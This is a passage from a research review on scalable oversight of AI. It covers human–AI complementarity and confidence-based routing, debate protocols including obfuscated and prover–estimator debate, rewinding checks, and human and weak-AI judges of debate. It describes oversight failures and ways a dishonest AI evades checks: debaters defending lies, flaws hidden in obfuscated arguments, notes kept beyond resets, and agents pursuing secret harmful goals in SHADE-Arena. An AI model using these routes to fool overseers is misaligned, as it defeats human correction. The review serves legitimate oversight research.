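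Evidence helps only if people read it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people opened links to sources only 10–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on news claims, with the source documents one click away on the same page. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The figure was 83% among those who saw no explanation and about 56% among those who saw one, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking.

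However, the explanations did not make people more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Participants accepted 36% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39% with one that justified the verdict, and 32% with one that described the AI system's uncertainty. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. This partly conflicts with the Google DeepMind result, but all of Warren and colleagues' participants saw the AI system's verdict and how certain it was, which together had already caused over-reliance in the Google DeepMind study. Warren and colleagues' experiment therefore suggests that explanations do little further harm when the evidence is close at hand, but it does not test whether people do better without the verdict.

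Withholding the AI's conclusion has drawbacks too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who received an AI explanation missed more errors, but those who received only retrieved passages tended to reject AI answers too readily. The same problem appears in the Google DeepMind table, where people using the evidence display still gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of the sentences that the AI rater had judged correctly. Jain and colleagues also found that every display slowed raters down, especially search results alone, perhaps because there was so much to read.

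The AI rater's confidence was very useful for deciding which sentences a person needed to check, but showing it to that person did not help. Other ways of presenting uncertainty also have problems. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with an AI system more often but did not help them find its errors. A more structured display led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty the system reported.

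Another option is to show the full argument only after people have given their own answer. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. They first judged the claims alone. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI agents, and accepted a change only if the agent had the stronger case. On hidden test claims with known answers, their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over three rounds of review.

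When specialists were wrong and the agent was right, they switched to the correct answer about four times in five. When they were right and the agent was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer only about one time in six. They were experts whose full pay depended on passing hidden tests, so crowd workers might not do as well. Still, verdicts with reasons did much less harm here than in the Google DeepMind study, plausibly because the specialists committed to an answer first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which committing first reduced over-reliance, but they did not test this themselves.

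### How far to trust the reference labels

All the accuracy figures in the Google DeepMind study depend on labels that people made. The labellers had special training, and the researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate. But even expert labels can be unreliable on difficult claims. Huang and colleagues' specialists scored 60.8% when working alone, and four-fifths of their test claims contained a deliberate error, so they must have missed many of the errors. The Google DeepMind labels are probably much more accurate, because single sentences from chatbot answers are usually easier to check than claims from research reports, and a majority of three is more reliable than one person.

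Even a few wrong labels could matter, because the comparison between people and the AI rater depends on only 280 difficult sentences. The labellers and the crowd workers were all people searching the web, and they may have made some of the same mistakes. When a label repeats the crowd workers' mistake, the AI rater loses a point for a correct verdict and the human majority gains one for a wrong verdict. About 16 such labels, or 6% of the 280, would erase the lead of the unassisted majority. About 34 would erase the larger lead of the later raters with evidence.

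Audits of other collections show that this can happen. Huang and colleagues' AI fact-checker scored 84.6% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels. After examining its disagreements with the labels, they estimated its accuracy at 94.7%. Such an audit can correct a label only if somebody disputes it. In the specialists' reviews, when the specialist and the agent had both been wrong about a test claim, the specialist never changed to the right answer.

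The result may also depend on the particular raters and AI system. People would outperform a more accurate AI rater on fewer sentences, and trained fact-checkers might outperform the AI on more sentences than crowd workers did. Jain and colleagues therefore call complementarity a "moving target". Jain has since left Google and helped found a nonprofit that plans to build a combined human–AI judge, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). Fact-checking single sentences may also suit routing unusually well, because people can search for evidence that the AI rater missed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tried routing on a wider range of tasks and found that routing added only 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy of AI alone.

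## Combining human and AI judgement on other tasks

Routing worked on Google DeepMind's fact-checks because people did better than the AI rater on sentences where the rater's confidence was low. In 2026, Rishub Jain, first author of the fact-checking study, led two further studies that tried to repeat this on other tasks, such as answering questions about long stories, solving logic puzzles and spotting deception by AI systems. In both studies, people were right about many items that the AI system got wrong, but no method of combining human and AI judgements made much use of this.

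### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names the two ways a person and an AI system can disagree. The opportunity is the share of items on which the person is right and the AI system is wrong, so using the person's answer corrects an error. The risk is the share on which the reverse is true, so using the person's answer introduces an error.

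A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either of them had it. Its accuracy is the ceiling for any method that chooses between the two answers:

ceiling = AI system's accuracy + opportunity

The ceiling exceeds the accuracy of the better of the two by the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller.

The earlier of the two studies, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), provides an example. On its 952 test questions, the results were:

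| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 390 | 85 | 475 |
| People wrong | 266 | 211 | 477 |
| Total | 656 | 296 | 952 |

The AI system answered 656 of the 952 questions correctly (68.9%), and people answered 49.9% correctly. The opportunity is the 85 questions (8.9%) that only people got right, and the risk is the 266 (27.9%) that only the AI system got right. A router that chooses between their answers can therefore reach at most 77.8% accuracy (68.9 + 8.9), because both got the other 211 questions wrong.

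A real router gains a correct answer whenever it sends people one of the 85 opportunity questions and loses one whenever it sends them one of the 266 risk questions. If it chose questions at random, it would lose about three correct answers for every one it gained. To break even, it must be about three times as likely to send people any given opportunity question as any given risk question.

### How much people could add

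Xu and colleagues compared 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on 1,886 questions from nine existing collections. They left one collection out of the routing tests because the model scored 98.3% on it, and used part of the rest to set the router's thresholds. Several people answered each question, and the researchers used their most common answer. Participants could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so AI may have influenced some of the "unaided" answers.

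Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, most of them closer to the work of an overseer. For example, people had to decide whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. The researchers compared majority verdicts of three people with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table uses the figures for Sonnet:

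| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI system's accuracy | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Opportunity | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Risk | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Ceiling | 77.8% | 78.0% |

Routing should have been much easier in the second study, where the risk was only slightly larger than the opportunity. People and Sonnet were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. On one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out. Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that people would have allowed, but it was better at recognising safe tasks and accepted 15 that people refused.

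People complemented Sonnet better than a second AI model would have. Correct answers correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, but at 0.41 between people and either model. Perfect routing between the two models would have reached 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78.1% for Gemini with people and 79.1% for Sonnet with people. Although Gemini was more accurate than people overall, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight collections.

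These opportunities are probably larger than on typical tasks. Shi and colleagues looked for collections on which a trial model scored below 70%, and they most often rejected a collection because AI had nearly mastered it. For example, they dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%, which leaves an opportunity of at most 4.2%. The three models in these studies were also not their developers' strongest.

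Some of the disagreements may come from faulty labels. Both studies used SHADE-Arena, a set of records in which an AI agent does ordinary office work and may have secret instructions to do something harmful. Xu and colleagues labelled a record deceptive only if the agent completed the harmful task, so a rater who noticed a failed attempt would count as wrong. Shi and colleagues read one record that people had apparently misjudged because they followed the AI, and found that the agent had in fact leaked data as the AI described.

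### Why routing captured so little

In the first study, the best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. It sent only 9 of the 85 opportunity questions to people, so a net gain of four means it also replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was far too small to show whether a gain of this size was real.

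The model's average confidence on each type of question explains much of the failure:

| | Average AI confidence |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.81 |
| Only AI right | 0.77 |
| Only people right | 0.65 |
| Neither right | 0.52 |

The model was least confident on questions that people also got wrong, so asking them did not help. On average, its confidence was only slightly lower on the opportunity questions than on those it got right, and the scores for the two groups overlapped a lot. Even a confidence threshold chosen using the test answers would have reached only 69.5%.

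On the three sets of questions about deception, the model's confidence did no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. These sets made up less than a fifth of the test but contained a third of the opportunity questions. On SHADE-Arena, routing gained nothing, even though the model scored 57.8% and the ceiling was 79.7%.

Shi and colleagues tried many more ways to route. They measured confidence by asking the model, by checking how often five attempts agreed, and in other ways, with and without calibration. This gave 260 set-ups, each for one collection of tasks. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on each set-up's test items, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people alone or the AI system alone, whichever was better.

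That average gives small collections as much weight as large ones, so it makes routing look slightly worse than it was. Across all 3,163 test items, choosing between Sonnet and unaided people according to whose answers were more consistent raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. The gain was probably not due to chance, but perfect routing would have added 12.1 points.

Calibration alone could not solve the problem, because routing also needs discrimination, meaning that confidence is higher when the answer is right. A model that is right on 65% of items and always reports a confidence of 0.65 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help a router choose between items. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement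 among the human raters.

On 39 unsafe robot tasks, all three people gave the right answer and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. The router treated both sides as equally confident and settled the tie in Sonnet's favour. With Gemini, one of the rules fitted to the training items always chose the AI answer, so it missed all 418 human corrections available in the test.

An alternative is to route questions by their content. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting social manipulation, such as an AI tutor steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI system was better at spotting suspicious links. They suggested that a router could use such patterns. Shi and colleagues wrote the patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which then assigned each question to a person or the AI system. Accuracy was about one point lower than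 with AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The router did better on one set of deception questions and worse on questions about different cultures, so patterns from one group of tasks may not carry over to another.

### Help that passes on the AI's mistakes

Both studies also tried to make people more accurate before combining their answers with the AI system's. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the 122 test questions where the model was least confident. People's individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

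Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model's first answer was right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second. This kind of help adds little to a combined system, because the system already has the AI's answer.

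In the second study, help made people worse at correcting the AI. One group saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. For another group, Gemini split each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The opportunity and ceiling with help follow from the paper's other figures:

| | Sonnet's possible answers: without → with help | Gemini's parts: without → with help |
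|---|---|---|
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| People's accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |
| Ceiling | 78.0% → 72.4% | 76.6% → 71.4% |

The right-hand column shows how average accuracy can hide the loss. Gemini was right on about 63% of items, and people's 11.5-point improvement on those items added about 7.3 points to their overall accuracy. Their decline on the other 37% subtracted about 5.3 points. People therefore became two points more accurate overall, but the best result they could achieve together with Gemini fell by five points.

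In one item in the second study, a trading agent buys shares after insider tips and then tells its manager that the tips played a part. The message is labelled not deceptive, and three unaided people agreed. Three others, who saw Sonnet's argument that the agent was obscuring its reasons, all called the message deceptive, although each was less confident than most of the unaided raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send this item to people. The unaided raters would then have corrected Sonnet's mistake, but the raters who saw its argument would have repeated it.

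Giving people several answers to choose from did not make them consider the alternatives carefully. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred.

The size of these losses is uncertain because the comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited a separate group for each kind of help and have no record of assigning people at random. Each group rated the 640 robot tasks three times. The 11 unaided people averaged about 175 ratings each, while the 43 people with Gemini's help averaged about 45. Practice greatly improved raters in the fact-checking study, so the unaided group's extra practice may explain some of its advantage here.

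The models also had web search when they answered some of the factual questions alone, but not when they helped people. This probably explains much of a 26-point fall in people's accuracy on one set of factual questions when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. The researchers used the answers the AI gave alone to judge whether it was wrong, but these sometimes differed from the advice people saw.

In both studies the raters were online workers rather than experts. Xu and colleagues expect that the results could differ with specialists on difficult scientific questions. Specialists might also resist wrong advice better, as they did in the DeepFact experiment, where they gave their own verdict first.

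### When splitting a question loses the point

Xu and colleagues tested an earlier way of splitting questions on the same 122 test items. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts on average, answered them, and sent a person the parts where its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined all the answers into a verdict.

Splitting questions between the model and people helped when the parts were separate facts that someone could look up. On 20 questions that needed web searches, accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the model alone. On 16 questions about long stories, accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 37.5% for unaided people, but the model alone also scored 62.5%, and it had passed almost none of the parts to people. On 12 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%.

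On deception, all 17 verdicts were wrong. Unaided people got nine of these right, and the model alone got 14. The paper's introduction reports this as no improvement, but its detailed results give an accuracy of 0%. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model split the conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

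This resembles the marriage proposal in the book summaries, where a rater who saw only one passage could not tell that it was wrong. In the second study, Gemini had to explain how each part related to the original question, and the total failure did not recur. On one set of deception questions, people scored 48.0% with this help and 46.9% without it. But Gemini often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

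### Sampura Research's plan

Sampura Research, the nonprofit that Jain founded in 2026 with Joshua Jacob, also formerly of Google, works on this problem. Deccan Chronicle describes the project as a critical response to companies that use AI to oversee AI. According to its job advertisement *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, Sampura has an $11 million grant and plans to spend about $1 million a quarter on computing and human ratings, with a team of fewer than ten. By comparison, Jain's funding page for the second study, *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, lists an initial $20,000 from SPAR, a research mentoring programme.

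Sampura Research plans to build new test collections, a platform for human ratings and a public leaderboard that compares people, AI systems and combinations of the two as judges. It also wants to improve routing with "learning to defer", in which a router learns from past cases who was right instead of relying on confidence. Shi and colleagues made a first attempt at this with a small open model. Their router sent 95.8% of questions to people and did not consistently beat the better of the two judges, human or AI, across collections.

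To help raters, Shi and colleagues suggest showing them evidence without a verdict, or asking them to answer before they see any advice. They want to test both methods on mistakes the AI makes confidently, because routing by confidence would never send these to a person. The nonprofit hopes that AI companies will use its judges in training, evaluation and monitoring if the methods work.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts the value of a general benchmark for judges. In medicine, regulators test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient rather than declaring it safe for everything. The two studies give this objection some support, because the effect of AI help varied so much between tasks that an average would be a poor guide to any one use. With either kind of help, people's accuracy rose by more than 30 points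 on a set of questions about when to treat groups of people differently, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on the factual questions.

A reader of the nonprofit's announcement asked how a leaderboard could score judgements about cultural bias or dependence on AI companions when reasonable people disagree about the right verdict. The reader also pointed out that repeatedly improving judges against a fixed measure could reproduce the specification problem the judges are meant to address. Better judges might also speed up the development of more capable AI systems as much as they improve safety.

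An older objection is to the research direction itself. A reader pointed out that people's judgements about values can be unreliable, and Jain and colleagues proposed improving them through expert judgement, deliberation, incentives for careful thought and AI assistance. A critic still considered people too inconsistent for this to be the main plan. Jain and Jacob accept that AI alone may eventually be the best judge of AI, but they do not want to assume so before testing where people can still contribute.

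## Debate judged by people

In the routing studies, people often repeated an AI system's mistakes, and they rarely saw anyone argue against its answer. In a debate, two equally able AI systems defend opposed answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Each debater earns a reward for winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

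The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lying debater will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training will favour honest answers. After training, users can ask for an answer without holding a debate. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments assign the sides instead, so one debater has to defend a false answer.

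### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers as an example, and a small version shows how it works. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100. There are really 25, but the debater has counted 91, which looks like a prime and isn't. The judge can add small numbers and test a single one, but has no time to go through all hundred. The debater must therefore say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. Its opponent picks the half with the wrong count, and the debater has to split that half in the same way:

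| Range in dispute | Debater's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits only the number 91 is left. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13, and the debater loses. A range of a billion numbers would need only about 30 splits.

Debates in ordinary language should narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The debater traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes only the step that calls a software library. The debater cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check which version the company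 runs without reading the rest of the code.

The judge sees only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. Trusting the rest is reasonable only if the opponent could find the weakest point and had every reason to attack it.

### The complexity result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues also compare debate with classes of problems in complexity theory. A judge who can quickly check a proposed solution can settle any problem in NP. With an opponent, the judge can also settle questions such as "is there a move that wins against every reply?", because one debater names the move and the other looks for a reply that beats it. Each further turn allows a harder kind of question. If the number of turns can grow moderately with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however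 long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final claim. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. They also note that human judges may cling to what they already believe, misunderstand technical terms, or struggle with conclusions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other cannot refute.

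The assumption of unlimited computing power is a problem even in theory, because an honest debater might need an astronomical number of steps to defend the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which a manageable number of steps is enough, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For the code change, this would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism of every part. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long to produce even when the AI system's own calculation is short.

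### Flaws that neither side can find

Splitting the argument avoids writing it all out, but the opponent then has to tell which half is wrong. The opponent could do this in the prime-counting debate, but in an obfuscated argument both debaters know that there is a flaw somewhere and neither can find it.

Some encryption uses numbers several hundred digits long that are the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that such a number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claim for each one that it contains no factor. The opponent has run the test, so it knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to know which. If it guesses, the debate will probably end with a claim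 that happens to be true.

The opponent could explain the quick test instead, but the dishonest debater can reply that the explanation must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's is flawed but cannot say where. Spot checks help little, because a random sample will usually miss a single wrong step in a long argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem also arose in experiments with human debaters that the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. It affects other methods that split a task, including iterated amplification.

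### Prover–estimator debate

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. This subclaim is the next one to split.
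4. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges whether it is true.

If the prover has said "too low", its reward at the last step is 1 minus the estimator's probability if the subclaim is true, and 0 minus that probability if it is false. If the prover has said "too high", the sign is reversed. The estimator receives the negative of the prover's reward. Smaller rewards in earlier rounds penalise an estimator whose probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next.

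Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can identify which. The estimator can reject the main claim, report that exactly one subclaim is false, and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and objects that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Objecting that 90% is too high also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

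A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the main claim depends on all of them. The estimator can still insist that one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. It is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on any subclaim, so the prover can win only 0.1. If the argument had 1,000 necessary steps, the prover could win only 0.001, which is hard to distinguish from the zero a liar would get.

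The protocol therefore accepts true claims reliably only if the prover can find a stable argument for them. An argument has stability ρ if the main conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. By contrast, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

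If no stable argument exists, the protocol tends to reject the claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. Their proof also requires that an honest prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument, and lets the estimator use more computing power than the prover. The bound on this extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

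In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Barnes argued that a judge could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to do so without also rejecting long, honest arguments, and the protocol still rejects many of those. This seems right, although the result makes clear which arguments can pass. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a question with enough independent evidence has a stable argument, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

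In the same discussion, Irving agreed with a reader that the method could break if people systematically misjudged certain claims, and accepted that a prover much stronger than the estimator could hide things from it. Learning may be a further obstacle. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a first attempt to train a small model with the protocol, which did not produce truthful reasoning. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, still describes prover–estimator debate as avoiding obfuscation only where sufficiently stable arguments exist.

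### Questioning one AI system repeatedly

Debate also assumes that one of the two debaters will defend the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by using a single AI system, which may be dishonest, and a checker that can reset it. The checker saves the system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The system cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first.

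The method applies to calculations that combine many separate judgements, such as a person's answers to short questions, and whose result would stay the same if a small share of the answers changed. If changing up to 1% of the answers could never alter the result, then a false result requires more than 1% of them to be wrong. A checker who compares 300 random answers with the person's real judgements will then find at least one error about 95% of the time. The resets prevent the AI system from changing its answers once it knows which ones the checker will check. In a trial with an image classifier in place of a person, the checker needed about 76 judgements to verify calculations that contained up to 67 million.

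The guarantee fails if the AI system can store notes somewhere the reset does not reach. Guan and colleagues do not present the method as a solution to obfuscated arguments, and it would not help with the hardest ones. Neither it nor prover–estimator debate covers conclusions that a single hidden error would overturn.

### Early experiments

In experiments between 2022 and 2024, debate mostly helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer difficult questions about a story they had only a short time to read. A year later, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges and hired members of New York University's debate team to argue about it, quoting passages as evidence. Their judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for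 an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three explanations for the different results: the later debates were longer, the judges could not see the story, and the judges could ask questions. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, human judges also did better with AI debaters than with consultancy in 2024. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker AI models as judges and found that, when no text was hidden, these judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the questions directly. Hiding a text is a convenient way to imitate debaters who are more capable than the judge, but a debater who has read the story doesn't necessarily reason better than the judge.

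### A test with unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They collected 507 usable responses across five separate conditions from people recruited online. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of those found in living things. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false.

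Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, or that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

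A second group talked to a single adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement. A third read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic:

| | People | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53.1 → 57.1 |

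The improvement in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched away from it. With a single adviser, 41% of those who were wrong and 44% of those who were right changed their answers. People were about equally willing to follow the adviser whether it was right or wrong, and they came away much more confident. Having an opponent in the debate evidently helped people tell good arguments from bad ones.

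The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the two remaining conditions, people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Including them gives a better estimate of about ten points, with accuracy rising from 48.5% to 58.6% across 324 people.

Debate did not fully overcome people's starting beliefs. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people whose general belief was right, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those whose general belief was wrong. The second group improved more, but it had more room to improve and was still wrong more often than right. Irving and colleagues had worried about this kind of bias.

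### Related questions and confidence

If a debate teaches people about a topic, it should also help them answer questions that the debaters did not discuss. After the debate about American policy, for example, Carro and colleagues could ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People answered 58.4% of the questions that had not been discussed correctly, almost the same as the 57.6% for questions that the debate had covered.

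Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the evidence is weak. With 89 people, 58.4% is not clearly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be about 14 points in either direction. The researchers had also told the debaters to argue consistently with the general statements. Someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had existed could work out the answer about the accident without becoming a better judge more generally.

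People who were more confident after a debate were more often correct. Among people who read a debate alone or before a discussion with other people, 61.3% of all judgements were correct. This rose to 75.0% for judgements made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were just over a quarter of the total. An overseer could accept these verdicts and examine the rest in another way, but a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong. The confidence would also need to come from a debate, since a single adviser raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

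### Panels of judges

Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues tested this after their experiment by forming 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest final figure in the human experiments. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple majority in 45, so the weighting made little difference.

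Voting helps because judges make different mistakes. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority will be right about 61% of the time, and reaching 95% would take more than a hundred such judges. But people share misconceptions, and larger panels cannot correct those. After the debate, a panel's weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time when most of its members had begun with the right general belief, but only 44.4% of the time when most had begun with the wrong one.

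Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate. In one condition, people's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate. They then discussed it in groups of two to four in an online chat for three to ten minutes, after which they were more confident but their accuracy was 62.2%. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. On this evidence, panel members should vote separately.

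### How far this is from dependable oversight

A judge who picks the right one of two options 57.6% of the time is wrong more than four times in ten, too often for an overseer to safely accept or reject a single important output on that basis. The 57.6% figure comes from only 92 people and is not clearly above 50%, although the figure for the larger group of 324 is.

A weak preference for the truth could be more useful in training, because RLHF amplifies whatever most raters prefer. But it would also amplify the mistakes they share, and the results for panels suggest that such mistakes are common when people start with false beliefs.

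The experiment may underestimate what debate can do. The judges were untrained, read about 600 words and could not question the debaters, whereas judges in the 2023 experiment could ask questions and decide when to stop. The experiment may also make the task look too easy. Most of the questions depended on facts that anyone could look up, rather than on long chains of reasoning in which a flaw could go unnoticed. The debaters defended false statements that the researchers had chosen, and a system trained to win might find lies that are harder to expose. No subject experts checked the statements.

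Barnes wants future experiments to use well-informed, trained judges who study each debate in depth, and to test whether these judges almost always reach the right answer, not merely whether they do better than a comparison group. In debates about facts, human judges have so far done better than comparison groups but have not been right almost every time.

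## Debate judged by weaker AI models

A training run may include tens of thousands of debates, far too many for people to judge, so a developer would need an AI to judge most of them. Training on an AI's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge is often weaker than the model being trained, for example when a developer uses one generation of a model to oversee the next. Experiments from 2026 suggest that debate can help a weak judge, but some judges gain nothing, and debaters learn during training to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

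### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it, so it never has to attack an answer it considers right. Both argue for their positions, and a weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the full problem and solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

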